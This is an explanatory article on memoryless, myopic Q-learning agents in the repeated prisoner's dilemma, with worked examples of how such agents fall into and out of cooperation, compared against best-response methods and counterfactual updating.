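# Myopic Q-learning in repeated social dilemmas: when agents that learn only from their own rewards cooperate

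## What is a myopic Q-learner, and what dilemma does it face?

In Q-learning, a computer program, or agent, learns by trial and error which of its actions earns the highest payoff. The agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and updates it whenever it takes that action and receives a payoff. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in 1989 for a single agent in a world with fixed rules. A myopic Q-learner is a simpler version that estimates only the immediate payoff and ignores later ones. When two such agents play a game against each other, neither faces fixed rules, and their joint behaviour becomes hard to predict. The prisoner's dilemma is a good game for studying this because its textbook answer is so simple.

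### The game

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The standard values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the table, the player's payoff comes first and the opponent's second.

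| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The online introduction *Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* uses these same figures to argue for defection. Defecting earns a player 5 rather than 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the opponent defects. Defection is therefore a dominant action for both players, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone. Yet each player earns only 1 when both defect, compared with 3 when both cooperate.

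*A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) adds a further condition, 2P < T + S < 2R, which the standard game meets (2 < 5 < 6). When the game repeats, the right-hand inequality ensures that two players earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. In the standard game, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for cooperating.

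*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) gives a more everyday version. Alice and Bob each have two dollars, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and they split it equally, regardless of who invested. If both invest, each gets 2g dollars. If only one invests, the investor gets g and the other ends up with 2 + g. Whatever the other player does, keeping the money earns 2 − g dollars more than investing it, so defection is dominant for every such g. With g = 1.8, defecting gains a player only 20 cents, while each player is $1.60 better off if both invest than if neither does. The temptation to defect shrinks as g rises, and this will matter for learning agents.

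Repeating the game can sustain cooperation if the players remember earlier moves. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Defecting earns the player 2 more in the current round (5 instead of 3) but 2 less in every later round (1 instead of 3). With no known last round, a player who cares enough about the future does better to cooperate, so steady cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This equilibrium depends entirely on the threat of punishment, and players who remember nothing of earlier moves cannot punish anyone. Waltman and Kaymak point out that the only equilibrium for such players is to defect in every round. They left memory out mainly to simplify the analysis, but this also meant they studied the setting where cooperation looks hardest to achieve.

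### The learning rule

A memoryless learner, which the literature also calls "stateless" or "single-state", is in just that position. It stores no record of moves, only its two estimates, Q(C) and Q(D). The past can affect its choices only through those two numbers. Suppose it has just played action a and received payoff r. If it is also myopic, it then makes this change:

Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αr

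The learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight each update gives to the new payoff, and the old estimate gets the rest. At α = 1 the estimate is the action's most recent payoff. At α = 0.05 each payoff moves the estimate a twentieth of the way toward that payoff, so after ten plays of an action the original estimate still has about 60% of the weight.

The rule updates only the estimate of the action the agent played. We can see the effect in three rounds of the standard game. Suppose α is 0.5, the agent starts with Q(C) = 2.4 and Q(D) = 3, and it always plays the greedy action, the one with the higher estimate.

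| Round | Agent | Opponent | Payoff | Q(C) after | Q(D) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | 1 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 2 | C | C | 3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 1.35 | 2 |

In round 1 the agent defects against a defector, and Q(D) falls from 3 to 2, halfway to the reward of 1. Cooperation now has the higher estimate, although Q(C) has not changed. In round 2 the agent cooperates, the opponent happens to cooperate too, and Q(C) rises. In round 3 the agent cooperates again but the opponent defects, so Q(C) halves and defection becomes the greedy action again.

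Defecting in round 2 would have earned the agent a reward of 5, but the agent never observes this, so Q(D) stays at 2, its value from round 1, when the opponent was defecting. The dominance argument compares two actions against the same move by the opponent, whereas the learner compares two running averages from different rounds, in which the opponent may have moved differently.

The general rule covers a world with several states, that is, situations that the agent can tell apart. In the version of Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in state s′ makes the update

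Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The discount factor γ, from 0 to just under 1, is the weight of the best value the agent expects to obtain from there onwards. With γ = 0 the bracket shrinks to r. In a repeated game the state can be, say, the moves of the previous round, and this is the usual way to give a learner memory. A memoryless learner has only one state, so the labels s and s′ drop out.

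Both actions return such a learner to the same single state, so γ adds the same discounted future value to each. Waltman and Kaymak set γ to 0 because, with one state, today's action cannot affect tomorrow's payoffs. Against a learning opponent it can, since today's move changes what the opponent learns, but a memoryless agent has no way to represent that. If the opponent's behaviour never changed, a higher γ would raise both estimates by the same amount. Under unbroken mutual cooperation, for example, Q(C) approaches R = 3 when γ = 0 and R/(1 − γ) = 30 when γ = 0.9.

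While the estimates are still changing, γ does matter, because each estimate includes the bonus as it stood when the agent last played that action. In round 2, with the same estimates at the start of the round but γ = 0.9, the agent would have moved Q(C) towards 3 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 5.16 instead of 3. Q(C) would have reached 3.78 instead of 2.7, with Q(D) still at 2.

The word "myopic" is used in two senses. Strictly, it describes a learner with γ = 0. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, use it in roughly this sense, for players who give little weight to future rewards, though these players do have a state to condition on. Banchio and Mantegazza also call their algorithms myopic, but their agents lack memory instead, and the simulations use γ = 0.9. A learner can have either property without the other, so a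 result about one kind of "myopic" learner may not hold for the other.

### Exploration

An agent that always took the greedy action might never retry the alternative. Experimenters therefore make its choices partly random, usually by one of two rules.

Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent plays the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. The random pick can also be the greedy action, so with two actions the agent plays the non-greedy one with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, it plays the greedy action 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. Two agents that both favour defection will then both cooperate by chance with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or once in 400 rounds on average.

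Boltzmann exploration makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. After round 2 above, with Q(C) = 2.7 and Q(D) = 2, an agent with τ = 0.5 cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.4)), about 80%. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises this probability above 99.9%.

The two rules behave differently when the estimates are close. If the gap shrinks to 0.01, with cooperation still ahead, the ε-greedy agent still cooperates 95% of the time, while the Boltzmann agent at τ = 0.5 cooperates almost exactly half the time. If defection then gets the slightly higher estimate, the ε-greedy agent's cooperation rate falls from 95% to 5%, while the Boltzmann agent's barely changes. The Boltzmann rule also chooses an action less often the further its estimate falls below the best one, whereas an ε-greedy agent tries a terrible action as often as a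 nearly equal one. In many experiments ε or τ starts high and falls towards zero, so that the agents explore widely at first and later settle on the action with the higher estimate.

### Why the guarantee lapses

Watkins and Dayan proved that a single Q-learning agent's estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the agent stores them in a table, payoffs are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must also shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on will do). The proof further assumes that the average payoff of an action depends only on the current state and the action.

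An opponent who cooperates at random with a fixed probability q satisfies that assumption. Cooperating against such an opponent earns 3q on average, while defecting earns 1 + 4q, which is larger for every q. A myopic learner that meets the theorem's conditions will therefore end up preferring defection, the dominant action.

If the opponent is also learning, q changes over time, so the estimate has no fixed true value to approach. The payoff from cooperating may be close to 3 a round for a while and close to 0 some hundreds of rounds later, partly because of the learner's own moves. Banchio and Mantegazza call Q-learning "misspecified" as a rule for playing games, because the agent estimates values as a function of its own action alone, while its payoff depends on both players' actions. Against a fixed opponent, it would find the best response, the action with the highest payoff against what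 the opponent is doing, but it isn't guaranteed to settle when it plays another learner.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, called agents of this kind independent learners. An independent learner applies the single-agent method and ignores other agents, observing only its own action and payoff in each round. They compared it with the joint action learner, which sees the other agent's moves, keeps a value for every combination of actions and estimates how often the other agent plays each action. In the standard game, a joint action learner would hold four values, soon equal to 3, 0, 5 and 1, and could tell from them that defection is better whatever it expects its opponent to do. An independent learner cannot tell this because it holds only two values, one for each of its own actions.

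In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, the extra information made little difference, and both kinds of learner converged to an equilibrium. But those were games of common interest, in which both agents always receive the same reward. The result doesn't show that the same would happen in a game where one player's best payoff is the other's worst.

### Experiments that disagreed

Waltman and Kaymak set out an argument, which they credit to Bowling and Veloso, that rules out cooperation between memoryless learners in some cases. If both learners have settled, each faces a stationary opponent, so the single-agent guarantee applies again and each must be playing a best response. Two best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium, and without memory the only one is mutual defection. The argument does not cover learners that never settle, or learners that cut their exploration so far that a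 wrong estimate goes uncorrected.

The first experiments fitted it well. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran Q-learners against one another and against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's last move. They varied the length of history the agents could see, the type of memory and the exploration schedule. Every learner found the optimal play against Tit-for-Tat. Learning against another learner was harder, and agents with longer histories did best. Pairs with no memory always learned to defect. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017), in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game*, describe the memoryless result the same way, and Waltman and Kaymak report that Littman and Stone found something similar in 2001.

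The results were different in earlier simulations of Cournot competition. In this setting, firms choose how much to produce, and each is tempted to produce more than is good for the group. Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners cooperated, though usually not fully, and Kimbrough and Lu had reported much the same in 2003. The learning rate alone cannot explain the difference, because Kimbrough and Lu used α = 0.2, as did Sandholm and Crites.

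Memoryless Q-learners sometimes cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma too. Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, analysed memoryless learners with infinitely small learning steps and found that, from some starting estimates, they earn more on average than they would at the Nash equilibrium. Moriyama and colleagues tested memoryless agents that were strictly myopic (γ = 0), with an ordinary step size (α = 0.25) and an exploration rate of ε = 0.1. They raised R to 4.1, kept the other standard payoffs, and had pairs of agents play 100,000 rounds in all. Both agents defected in 83% of the rounds and both cooperated in 11%, more than forty times the rate that random exploration alone would produce between two agents that favour defection. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, has since derived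 a formula, based on the learning rate and the payoffs, for whether pairs of memoryless learners that explore enough and then stop end up cooperating or defecting.

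## How does it differ from a player who best-responds?

In most of game theory's older models of players who adjust to their opponents, the player works out the best response or moves towards it step by step. Such players always end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. A Q-learner also favours whichever action seems to give the higher reward, yet it sometimes cooperates, mainly because in each round it updates only its estimate for the action it took and leaves the other unchanged.

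### Three players who end up defecting

The simplest best-responder plays whichever action earns the higher payoff against the opponent's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma that is always defection, so two such players will both defect from round 2 onwards, whatever they play in round 1.

In fictitious play, a player calculates how often the opponent has cooperated across all past rounds, treats that frequency as a fixed probability q, and plays the best response to it. In the standard game, the expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and 1 + 4q for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + q. If the opponent has cooperated in seven rounds out of ten, for example, the payoffs are 2.1 and 3.8. Since 1 + q is positive for every possible record, defection is always the best response. In some other games, fictitious play never settles because each player's changing record keeps altering the other's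 best response. Even a player using a smoothed best response, which only makes the better action more likely, would defect more often than cooperate.

A player using gradient ascent doesn't jump to the best response. It has a probability p of cooperating, and it repeatedly shifts p a little in whichever direction raises its expected payoff. In the standard game that payoff is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

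and its slope with respect to p is −(1 + q). The lead of defection in fictitious play has reappeared with a minus sign. Whatever the opponent does, the slope lies between −1 and −2, so p always falls. If both players start at p = 0.9 and move by a tenth of the slope each time, p goes to 0.71, then 0.54, then 0.39, and reaches zero at the seventh step.

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) studied games with two players and two actions in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, first presented in 2000. They proved that with infinitely small steps, either the players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to those of one. If the strategies stop changing, they must be at an equilibrium, because a player who could still gain by changing p would keep changing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is p = 0 for both players.

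These methods all need information that a Q-learner does without.

| Method | What the player uses | What it does in the standard game |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the last move | Its own payoff table and the opponent's last move | Defects from round 2 |
| Fictitious play | Its own payoff table and the opponent's past frequencies | Defects once it has a record to reply to |
| Gradient ascent | Its own payoff table and the opponent's current probability of cooperating | Cooperates less and less, then never |
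| Memoryless Q-learning | Its own action and the payoff it received | Sometimes cooperates for long periods |

Singh and colleagues assume even more for gradient ascent, namely that each player knows both payoff tables, although the slope depends only on the player's own table. They also note that a player who sees only the opponent's last move can use a noisy version of the method. In the standard game, this version replaces q with 0 or 1, which gives a slope of −1 or −2, so p still falls every time.

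Unlike a player who best-responds, a Q-learner has no payoff table in which to look up the reward the other action would have given. This matters more than not seeing the opponent's move, because the four payoffs in the standard game are all different, so an agent with the table could infer that move from its own reward. A reward of 3, for instance, can only mean that both players cooperated.

The learner therefore has to compare payoffs from different rounds. Suppose the opponent cooperated in a fraction x of the rounds in which the learner cooperated, and in a fraction y of those in which it defected. If the estimates were simple averages, Q(C) would be 3x and Q(D) would be 1 + 4y. With x = 0.9 and y = 0.3, cooperation looks better, at 2.7 against 2.2. A best-responder uses the same frequency for both actions, so defection always has the higher expected payoff. For cooperation to come out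 ahead, y must be below one half and x must be well above y, which means the opponent cooperated much more often when the learner cooperated than when it defected. Two learners can produce this pattern by accident if their estimates rise and fall together, although a memoryless opponent cannot produce it deliberately.

Wunder and colleagues compared gradient ascent with Q-learning in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4 and the other standard payoffs. The gradient players settled on mutual defection and earned 1 each. The Q-learners, with γ = 0, ε = 0.1 and very small learning steps, averaged about 2.75 and 2.45, but low initial estimates led them to mutual defection too. Wunder and colleagues attribute the difference to how behaviour changes, which is gradual under gradient ascent but sudden when an ε-greedy learner switches its greedy action. The action it has just abandoned then gets very few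 updates, so it can keep a high estimate even though it is not a best response.

### Must learners that converge reach a Nash equilibrium?

Waltman and Kaymak credit Bowling and Veloso with the argument that Q-learners that settle should end up best-responding to each other anyway, which would make the outcome a Nash equilibrium. Waltman and Kaymak observe that this seems to rule out the cooperation they had found in their own Cournot simulations. But the argument assumes that the learners settle and that they keep sampling both actions, and either assumption can fail.

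If the learning rate is fixed and the agents keep exploring, the estimates never settle completely. Take a learner with Q(C) = 3 and α = 0.1 whose opponent nearly always cooperates. One exploratory defection by the opponent cuts Q(C) to 2.7, and the next few rounds of cooperation bring it back up. Small movements like this matter only if they change which action has the higher estimate, which they sometimes do. In the simulations of Banchio and Mantegazza, pairs of learners kept switching between periods of cooperation and defection. Wunder and colleagues found that some starting estimates lead to a pattern that never repeats exactly and persists however small the learning rate is. The convergence argument does not apply to such pairs, because they never converge.

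Learning can settle even when agents don't sample every action. Suppose two myopic learners never explore, and both have Q(C) = 3 and Q(D) = 2. Both cooperate and receive 3, which equals Q(C), so their Q-values don't change and they cooperate in every later round. Defecting would yield 5, but neither agent ever defects, so neither corrects its value for Q(D). The learners have fully converged, but not to a Nash equilibrium.

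Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, showed that this holds more generally. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and simple price competition, memoryless Q-learners that don't explore always end up repeating the same action as each other, which can be any of the available actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, they end up in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on the starting estimates and any random tie-breaks. One player cannot exploit the other forever, because the exploited player's Q(C) keeps falling until defection has the higher estimate.

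Experimenters usually let their agents explore, but often at a rate that shrinks towards zero. Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires infinitely many tries of each action, so whether its premise holds depends on how fast the rate shrinks. In one set of experiments, Waltman and Kaymak set the exploration rate ε to 0.99999 raised to the power t in round t. Over an infinitely long game, that schedule produces about 100,000 random choices, about half of them on the non-greedy action. Exploration then stops for good, so the premise fails. If ε shrank like 1/t instead, the expected number of random choices would grow without limit.

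Waltman and Kaymak define convergence by behaviour, so an agent converges to an action if the probability that it plays that action tends to 1. They proved that two memoryless learners can converge to mutual cooperation in this sense, given a learning rate of 1, Boltzmann exploration with a temperature close to zero, and payoffs that make mutual cooperation sufficiently attractive. This doesn't contradict Watkins and Dayan's theorem, which requires a learning rate that shrinks over time. At α = 1 the learner does no averaging, so Q(D) is just the payoff from its most recent defection. If the opponent also defected in that round, Q(D) is 1 and stays there until the agent next defects.

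If ε-greedy agents never stop exploring, the conclusion of the convergence argument does hold in the long run. Xu and Zhao kept ε constant, worked out how often each outcome occurs over an infinitely long game, and only then let ε shrink towards zero. As it does, the share of time spent in anything other than mutual defection also shrinks to zero. Mutual defection survives because one agent experimenting alone cannot disturb it. With γ = 0, the estimates under mutual defection settle at Q(C) = 0 and Q(D) = 1. An agent that then tries cooperating alone earns 0, as its estimate predicts, and its opponent earns 5, which only raises the opponent's Q(D). Q(C) rises only if both agents cooperate in the same round. The theorem doesn't limit how long the agents take to reach this state, and they may cooperate for a very long time first.

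### Updating the action not taken

Suppose that after each round the learner also finds out what its other action would have paid against the opponent's actual move. It can then update both estimates, a method known as counterfactual or synchronous updating. The rule for each action a becomes

Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + α[r(a) + γ max Q]

where r(a) is what action a would have earned in that round. The term γ max Q is the same for both actions, so it cancels when we subtract one update from the other. Writing G for the gap Q(D) − Q(C), and d for the difference between the two payoffs in that round, we get

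G ← (1 − α)G + αd

In the standard game, d is 5 − 3 = 2 if the opponent cooperated and 1 − 0 = 1 if the opponent defected. In any prisoner's dilemma, d is either T − R or P − S, and both are positive. The gap therefore moves towards a positive number in every round, whatever the opponent does. Once the gap is positive it stays positive, because a weighted average of two positive numbers is positive.

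The three-round example from the previous section shows the difference. The learner again starts with Q(C) = 2.4, Q(D) = 3, α = 0.5 and γ = 0, and the opponent makes the same moves.

| Round | Opponent | C would pay | D would pay | Q(C) after | Q(D) after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | C | 3 | 5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | D | 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.25 | 1.2 |

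The ordinary learner switched to cooperation in round 2 because Q(D) had fallen to 2 while Q(C) was still 2.4. Here the learner also lowers Q(C), because cooperating in round 1 would have given a payoff of 0, so it defects in every round.

The learning rate affects only how long this takes. If the gap starts at −2, strongly in favour of cooperation, and the opponent always cooperates, the gap after n rounds is 2 − 4(1 − α)ⁿ. It turns positive after 7 rounds at α = 0.1 and after 69 rounds at α = 0.01. An opponent who always defects delays the change the longest, to 11 and 110 rounds, because d is then only 1.

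An ordinary myopic learner that starts with Q(C) = 3 and Q(D) = 1 against the same constant cooperator also needs seven updates of Q(D) at α = 0.1 before Q(D) exceeds Q(C). But with ε = 0.1 it defects on average only once in 20 rounds until then, so those seven updates take about 140 rounds on average. At α = 0.01, the switch takes nearly 1,400 rounds. Against a fixed opponent, slow learning only delays the switch to defection. A learning opponent may well have changed its behaviour in the meantime, and Q(D) will then mix payoffs from before and after the change.

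Greedy, myopic Q-learning (γ = 0) becomes a form of best-response play if it uses counterfactual updating, which also updates the action the agent didn't take. If α = 1, each estimate is the payoff the action would have earned against the opponent's last move, so the greedy action is the best reply to that move. If α = 1/n in round n, each estimate is the average payoff the action would have earned against all the opponent's moves so far, and choosing the action with the higher estimate is fictitious play. A fixed α between 0 and 1 gives a version of fictitious play in which older moves gradually lose weight.

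One such learner is enough to end cooperation. It switches to defection whatever its opponent does, so an ordinary Q-learner paired with it then faces an opponent that almost always defects. The ordinary learner's Q(C) falls towards 0, and if it keeps exploring it will learn to defect too. Both then earn about 1 a round, so the extra information leaves them worse off than two ordinary learners that managed to cooperate. The counterfactual payoffs were accurate for each single round, since defecting on a cooperator would have earned 5. But they hold the opponent's move fixed, so they leave out how the opponent will respond to the defection later.

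Xu and Zhao extended the result to their wider class of games, in which no single action need be dominant. With counterfactual updating, two learners can only end up at the Nash equilibrium, whatever their starting estimates and even without exploration. As long as one agent is not best-responding to the other, its estimate for the better reply must eventually overtake its estimate for its current action. All these games have a single equilibrium. In games with several, the effect on cooperation is less clear, and simulations of pricing and auctions with synchronous updates have given mixed results.

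### Equal learning rates

Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the difference between ordinary and counterfactual updating to how fast each estimate changes. They work in the small-step limit, where the learning rate goes to zero, updates become correspondingly frequent, and learning follows deterministic equations. In these equations, an ordinary learner updates each action's estimate at a rate of α times the probability that it plays that action. With ε = 0.1, the rate is 0.95α for the greedy action and 0.05α for the other.

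An action's relative learning rate is its own rate divided by the sum of the rates for all actions. The ordinary learner's relative rates are therefore 95% and 5%. A counterfactual learner updates both estimates every round, so its relative rates are 50% each. An ordinary learner could also get equal rates by choosing at random every round, but then it would never act on what it had learned.

Their theorem covers any game in which every player has a dominant action. If a learner's relative learning rates are equal for all its actions, it learns its dominant action, meaning that from some point on no other action has a higher estimate. This holds for any number of opponents, whatever algorithms they use. Learning in this sense is weaker than converging, since the estimates may keep changing and the agent may still explore.

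The theorem requires the learner to apply the same formula to every action, with one part that rises with the action's payoff and falls with its current estimate, and another part that is identical for all actions. Q-learning meets this requirement, with r − Q(a) as the first part and γ max Q as the second. The opponents must also keep playing each of their actions with at least some minimum probability, but this matters only if the dominant action ties with another against some of the opponents' moves. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is always strictly better, so the condition is unnecessary there. The theorem concerns the small-step limit, but the gap calculation above shows that counterfactual learners in the prisoner's dilemma behave the same way at any learning rate.

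The proof compares the dominant action's estimate with another action's when the two are equal. With equal rates, the dominant action's higher payoff pushes its estimate ahead at that moment, so no other estimate can overtake it. If the dominant action's estimate starts lower, the same advantage closes the gap until it catches up.

This reasoning fails when a learner updates its two estimates at unequal rates. Suppose two ordinary myopic learners both have Q(C) and Q(D) at about 2.5, with Q(D) very slightly higher, and explore with ε = 0.1. Each then defects 95% of the time. Against this opponent, defecting pays 1.2 on average and cooperating pays 0.15, so both estimates are too high, Q(C) by much more. If the rates were equal, Q(C) would fall nearly twice as fast as Q(D), and defection would keep the higher estimate. But the learners update Q(D) nineteen times as often as Q(C), so Q(D) falls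 about ten times as fast. Cooperation almost immediately has the higher estimate, even though it would have paid less than defection in every round.

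## How do two memoryless learners start and stop cooperating?

Two myopic learners that have settled into defection can stop defecting only if both happen to try cooperating in the same round. They may then cooperate for a long time, until one of them defects by chance. We can follow this process by hand in the standard game with γ = 0 and α = 0.5, where each update moves an estimate halfway towards the payoff received.

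### One spell of cooperation, round by round

After a long period of mutual defection, agents A and B both have Q(C) = 0 and Q(D) = 1. The table shows their estimates after each round. An asterisk marks a chance move, and all other moves are greedy.

| Round | A | B | A's Q(C) | A's Q(D) | B's Q(C) | B's Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | C* | C* | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
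| 2 | C | C | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 3 | C | C | 2.63 | 1 | 2.63 | 1 |
| 4 | D* | C | 2.63 | 3 | 1.31 | 1 |
| 5 | D | C | 2.63 | 4 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 6 | D | D | 2.63 | 2.5 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 7 | C | D | 1.31 | 2.5 | 0.66 | 3 |
| 8 | D | D | 1.31 | 1.75 | 0.66 | 2 |
| 9 | D | D | 1.31 | 1.38 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 10 | D | D | 1.31 | 1.19 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 11 | C | D | 0.66 | 1.19 | 0.66 | 3.13 |
| 12 | D | D | 0.66 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 2.06 |

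In round 1 the payoff of 3 raises both agents' Q(C) to 1.5, above Q(D), so they go on cooperating by choice. Neither Q(D) has changed, so neither agent has learned that defecting would now earn it 5.

A defects by accident in round 4. Its Q(D) jumps from 1 to 3, just above its Q(C) of 2.63, so it keeps defecting. B receives 0 and its Q(C) halves to 1.31. That is still above its Q(D) of 1, so B cooperates once more, receives 0 again, and then switches to defection.

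Once both are defecting, A's payoff drops from 5 to 1, and one round lowers its Q(D) from 4 to 2.5. A's Q(C) is still 2.63, the value from round 3, when B was cooperating, so A goes back to cooperating in round 7. B keeps defecting because its Q(C) has fallen to 0.66 and mutual defection can never bring its Q(D) below 1. A's attempt gives A a payoff of 0 and B a payoff of 5, which raises B's Q(D). After three more rounds of mutual defection, A tries again with the same result. This leaves A's Q(C) below 1 as well, so both agents will defect until they next happen to cooperate in the same round.

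A's second attempt starts from a lower estimate than its first. Xu and Zhao point out that when a learner gives up a greedy action, that action's estimate must have fallen since the learner took it up. The other estimates don't change while the learner is taking the greedy action, so that action can lose its lead only if its own estimate drops. Without more luck, A would therefore eventually run out of attempts.

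### The frozen estimate

While both agents defect, each agent's Q(D) moves a fraction α of the remaining distance to 1 every round, but its Q(C) changes only when the agent explores. If Q(C) is above 1, continued mutual defection eventually brings Q(D) below it, and the agent tries cooperating again. Cooperation restarts if both agents do this at about the same time, but in the trace only A did.

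The pair would have returned to cooperation if B had also defected by chance in round 5, right after the first accidental defection. Both would have received 1, lowering A's Q(D) from 3 to 2 and leaving B's at 1. Their Q(C) values would have stayed at 2.63 for A and 1.31 for B, so both would have cooperated in round 6.

*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) gives the general reason. As long as an agent's higher estimate lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, matching moves push both agents towards cooperation, because joint cooperation raises Q(C) and joint defection lowers Q(D). Mismatched moves push both towards defection, because the lone defector's Q(D) rises and the lone cooperator's Q(C) falls. Compte's simulated learners, which are memoryless but have γ above 0, go through "disorganized phases" much like rounds 4 to 11, in which lone cooperation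 alternates with mutual defection. Some of these phases end with the agents matching moves again, but others last so long that the estimates sink too low for cooperation to restart.

B started defecting soon after A did because cooperating had earned it 0 twice in a row, and it would have done the same if a coin had been choosing A's moves. B has no record of what A did, and A, with γ = 0, gives no weight to the rewards it will lose later by defecting. The sequence can still look like punishment and forgiveness from outside, because A tries cooperating again a little later. Banchio and Mantegazza also rule out retaliation as the explanation for the cycles in their simulations, and they prove that a version of the cycle persists in the small-step limit if exploration is low enough.

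If cooperation depends on both agents switching back together, it should fail when they can't switch at the same moment. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* with two memoryless learners that each chose a high or a low price, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. For the first 100,000 updates, both agents revised their prices at the same moments and alternated between cooperating and defecting. Then each agent began revising at separate, random times. Their estimates fell, and they ended up defecting most of the time. When one agent switched to the high price, the other was still charging the low one, so the attempt failed, as A's did in rounds 7 and 11. The published trace shows one representative run, but the same learners with 20 available prices, averaged over 100 runs, also did little better than competitive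 firms when their updates were fully independent.

### Getting out of mutual defection

In the trace, one joint cooperation was enough to make both agents favour cooperation. Whether this works depends on the learning rate and the payoffs. After a long period of mutual defection the estimates are at their worst for cooperation, with Q(C) = S and Q(D) = P. One joint cooperation moves Q(C) to

(1 − α)S + αR

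and this is above P when

α > (P − S)/(R − S).

In the standard game, the right-hand side is 1/3. At α = 0.5, Q(C) rises to 1.5 and the agents keep cooperating. At α = 0.25, Q(C) reaches only 0.75, so both agents immediately return to defecting.

An agent below the threshold can still get out if several joint cooperations come close together. After n of them, with nothing in between to pull Q(C) down, Q(C) is R − (R − S)(1 − α)ⁿ, which is above P when

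(1 − α)ⁿ < (R − P)/(R − S).

At α = 0.25 in the standard game, two joint cooperations close together are enough to start cooperation, but they are usually far apart. With ε = 0.1, two defecting agents cooperate together about once in 400 rounds, and in that time each also cooperates alone about 19 times. Each lone attempt cuts Q(C) by a quarter, so the effect of the first joint cooperation has almost disappeared by the time the second occurs.

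Compte's simulations show how much this matters. The payoffs were T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5, and the agents started out favouring defection. By the formula above, agents starting from the worst-case estimates need two joint cooperations at α = 0.5, three at α = 0.3 and nine at α = 0.1. (A positive γ doesn't change these numbers, because the same future value enters both estimates while defection remains the greedy action.) With ε = 0.1, Compte found that the chance of leaving mutual defection within 10,000 rounds was 92% at α = 0.5, 20% at α = 0.3 and zero at α = 0.1. Even at α = 0.5, the agents cooperated jointly in only about 16% of rounds, because they kept returning to mutual defection.

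The worst-case calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that Q(D) has already fallen all the way to P. An agent that has recently defected against a cooperator has a higher Q(D). Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2014), in *Cooperation-Eliciting Prisoner's Dilemma Payoffs for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, worked out the condition for this case. Suppose an agent with worst-case estimates receives T once, and mutual defection then continues for l rounds. With γ = 0, one joint cooperation brings Q(C) level with Q(D) or above it if

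(1 − α)S + αR ≥ P + α(1 − α)ˡ(T − P).

The last term is what remains of the windfall. In the standard game at α = 0.5, the two sides are equal after two rounds of mutual defection, and cooperation is clearly ahead from the third. The windfall is also an obstacle in the trace. If A and B had both cooperated by chance in round 13, each agent's Q(C) would have risen to 1.83. This would have exceeded A's Q(D) of 1.09 but not B's, which was still 2.06 after A's last attempt at cooperation.

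### How long a spell lasts

In the trace, A switched to defection after receiving the temptation payoff once. With a smaller learning rate and a higher reward for cooperating, a spell of cooperation can survive several chance defections. Moriyama and colleagues measured this in their 2017 experiment with R = 4.1, α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1. They raised R because the threshold above requires R to be more than 4 at α = 0.25, so with R = 3 a single joint cooperation could never have reversed worst-case estimates.

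Over 100 runs of 1,000 games each, both agents cooperated in 11% of games, compared with the 0.25% expected from joint exploration alone. When both favour cooperation, they both cooperate in about 90% of games (0.95 × 0.95), so the pairs must have spent roughly an eighth of their time in cooperative spells.

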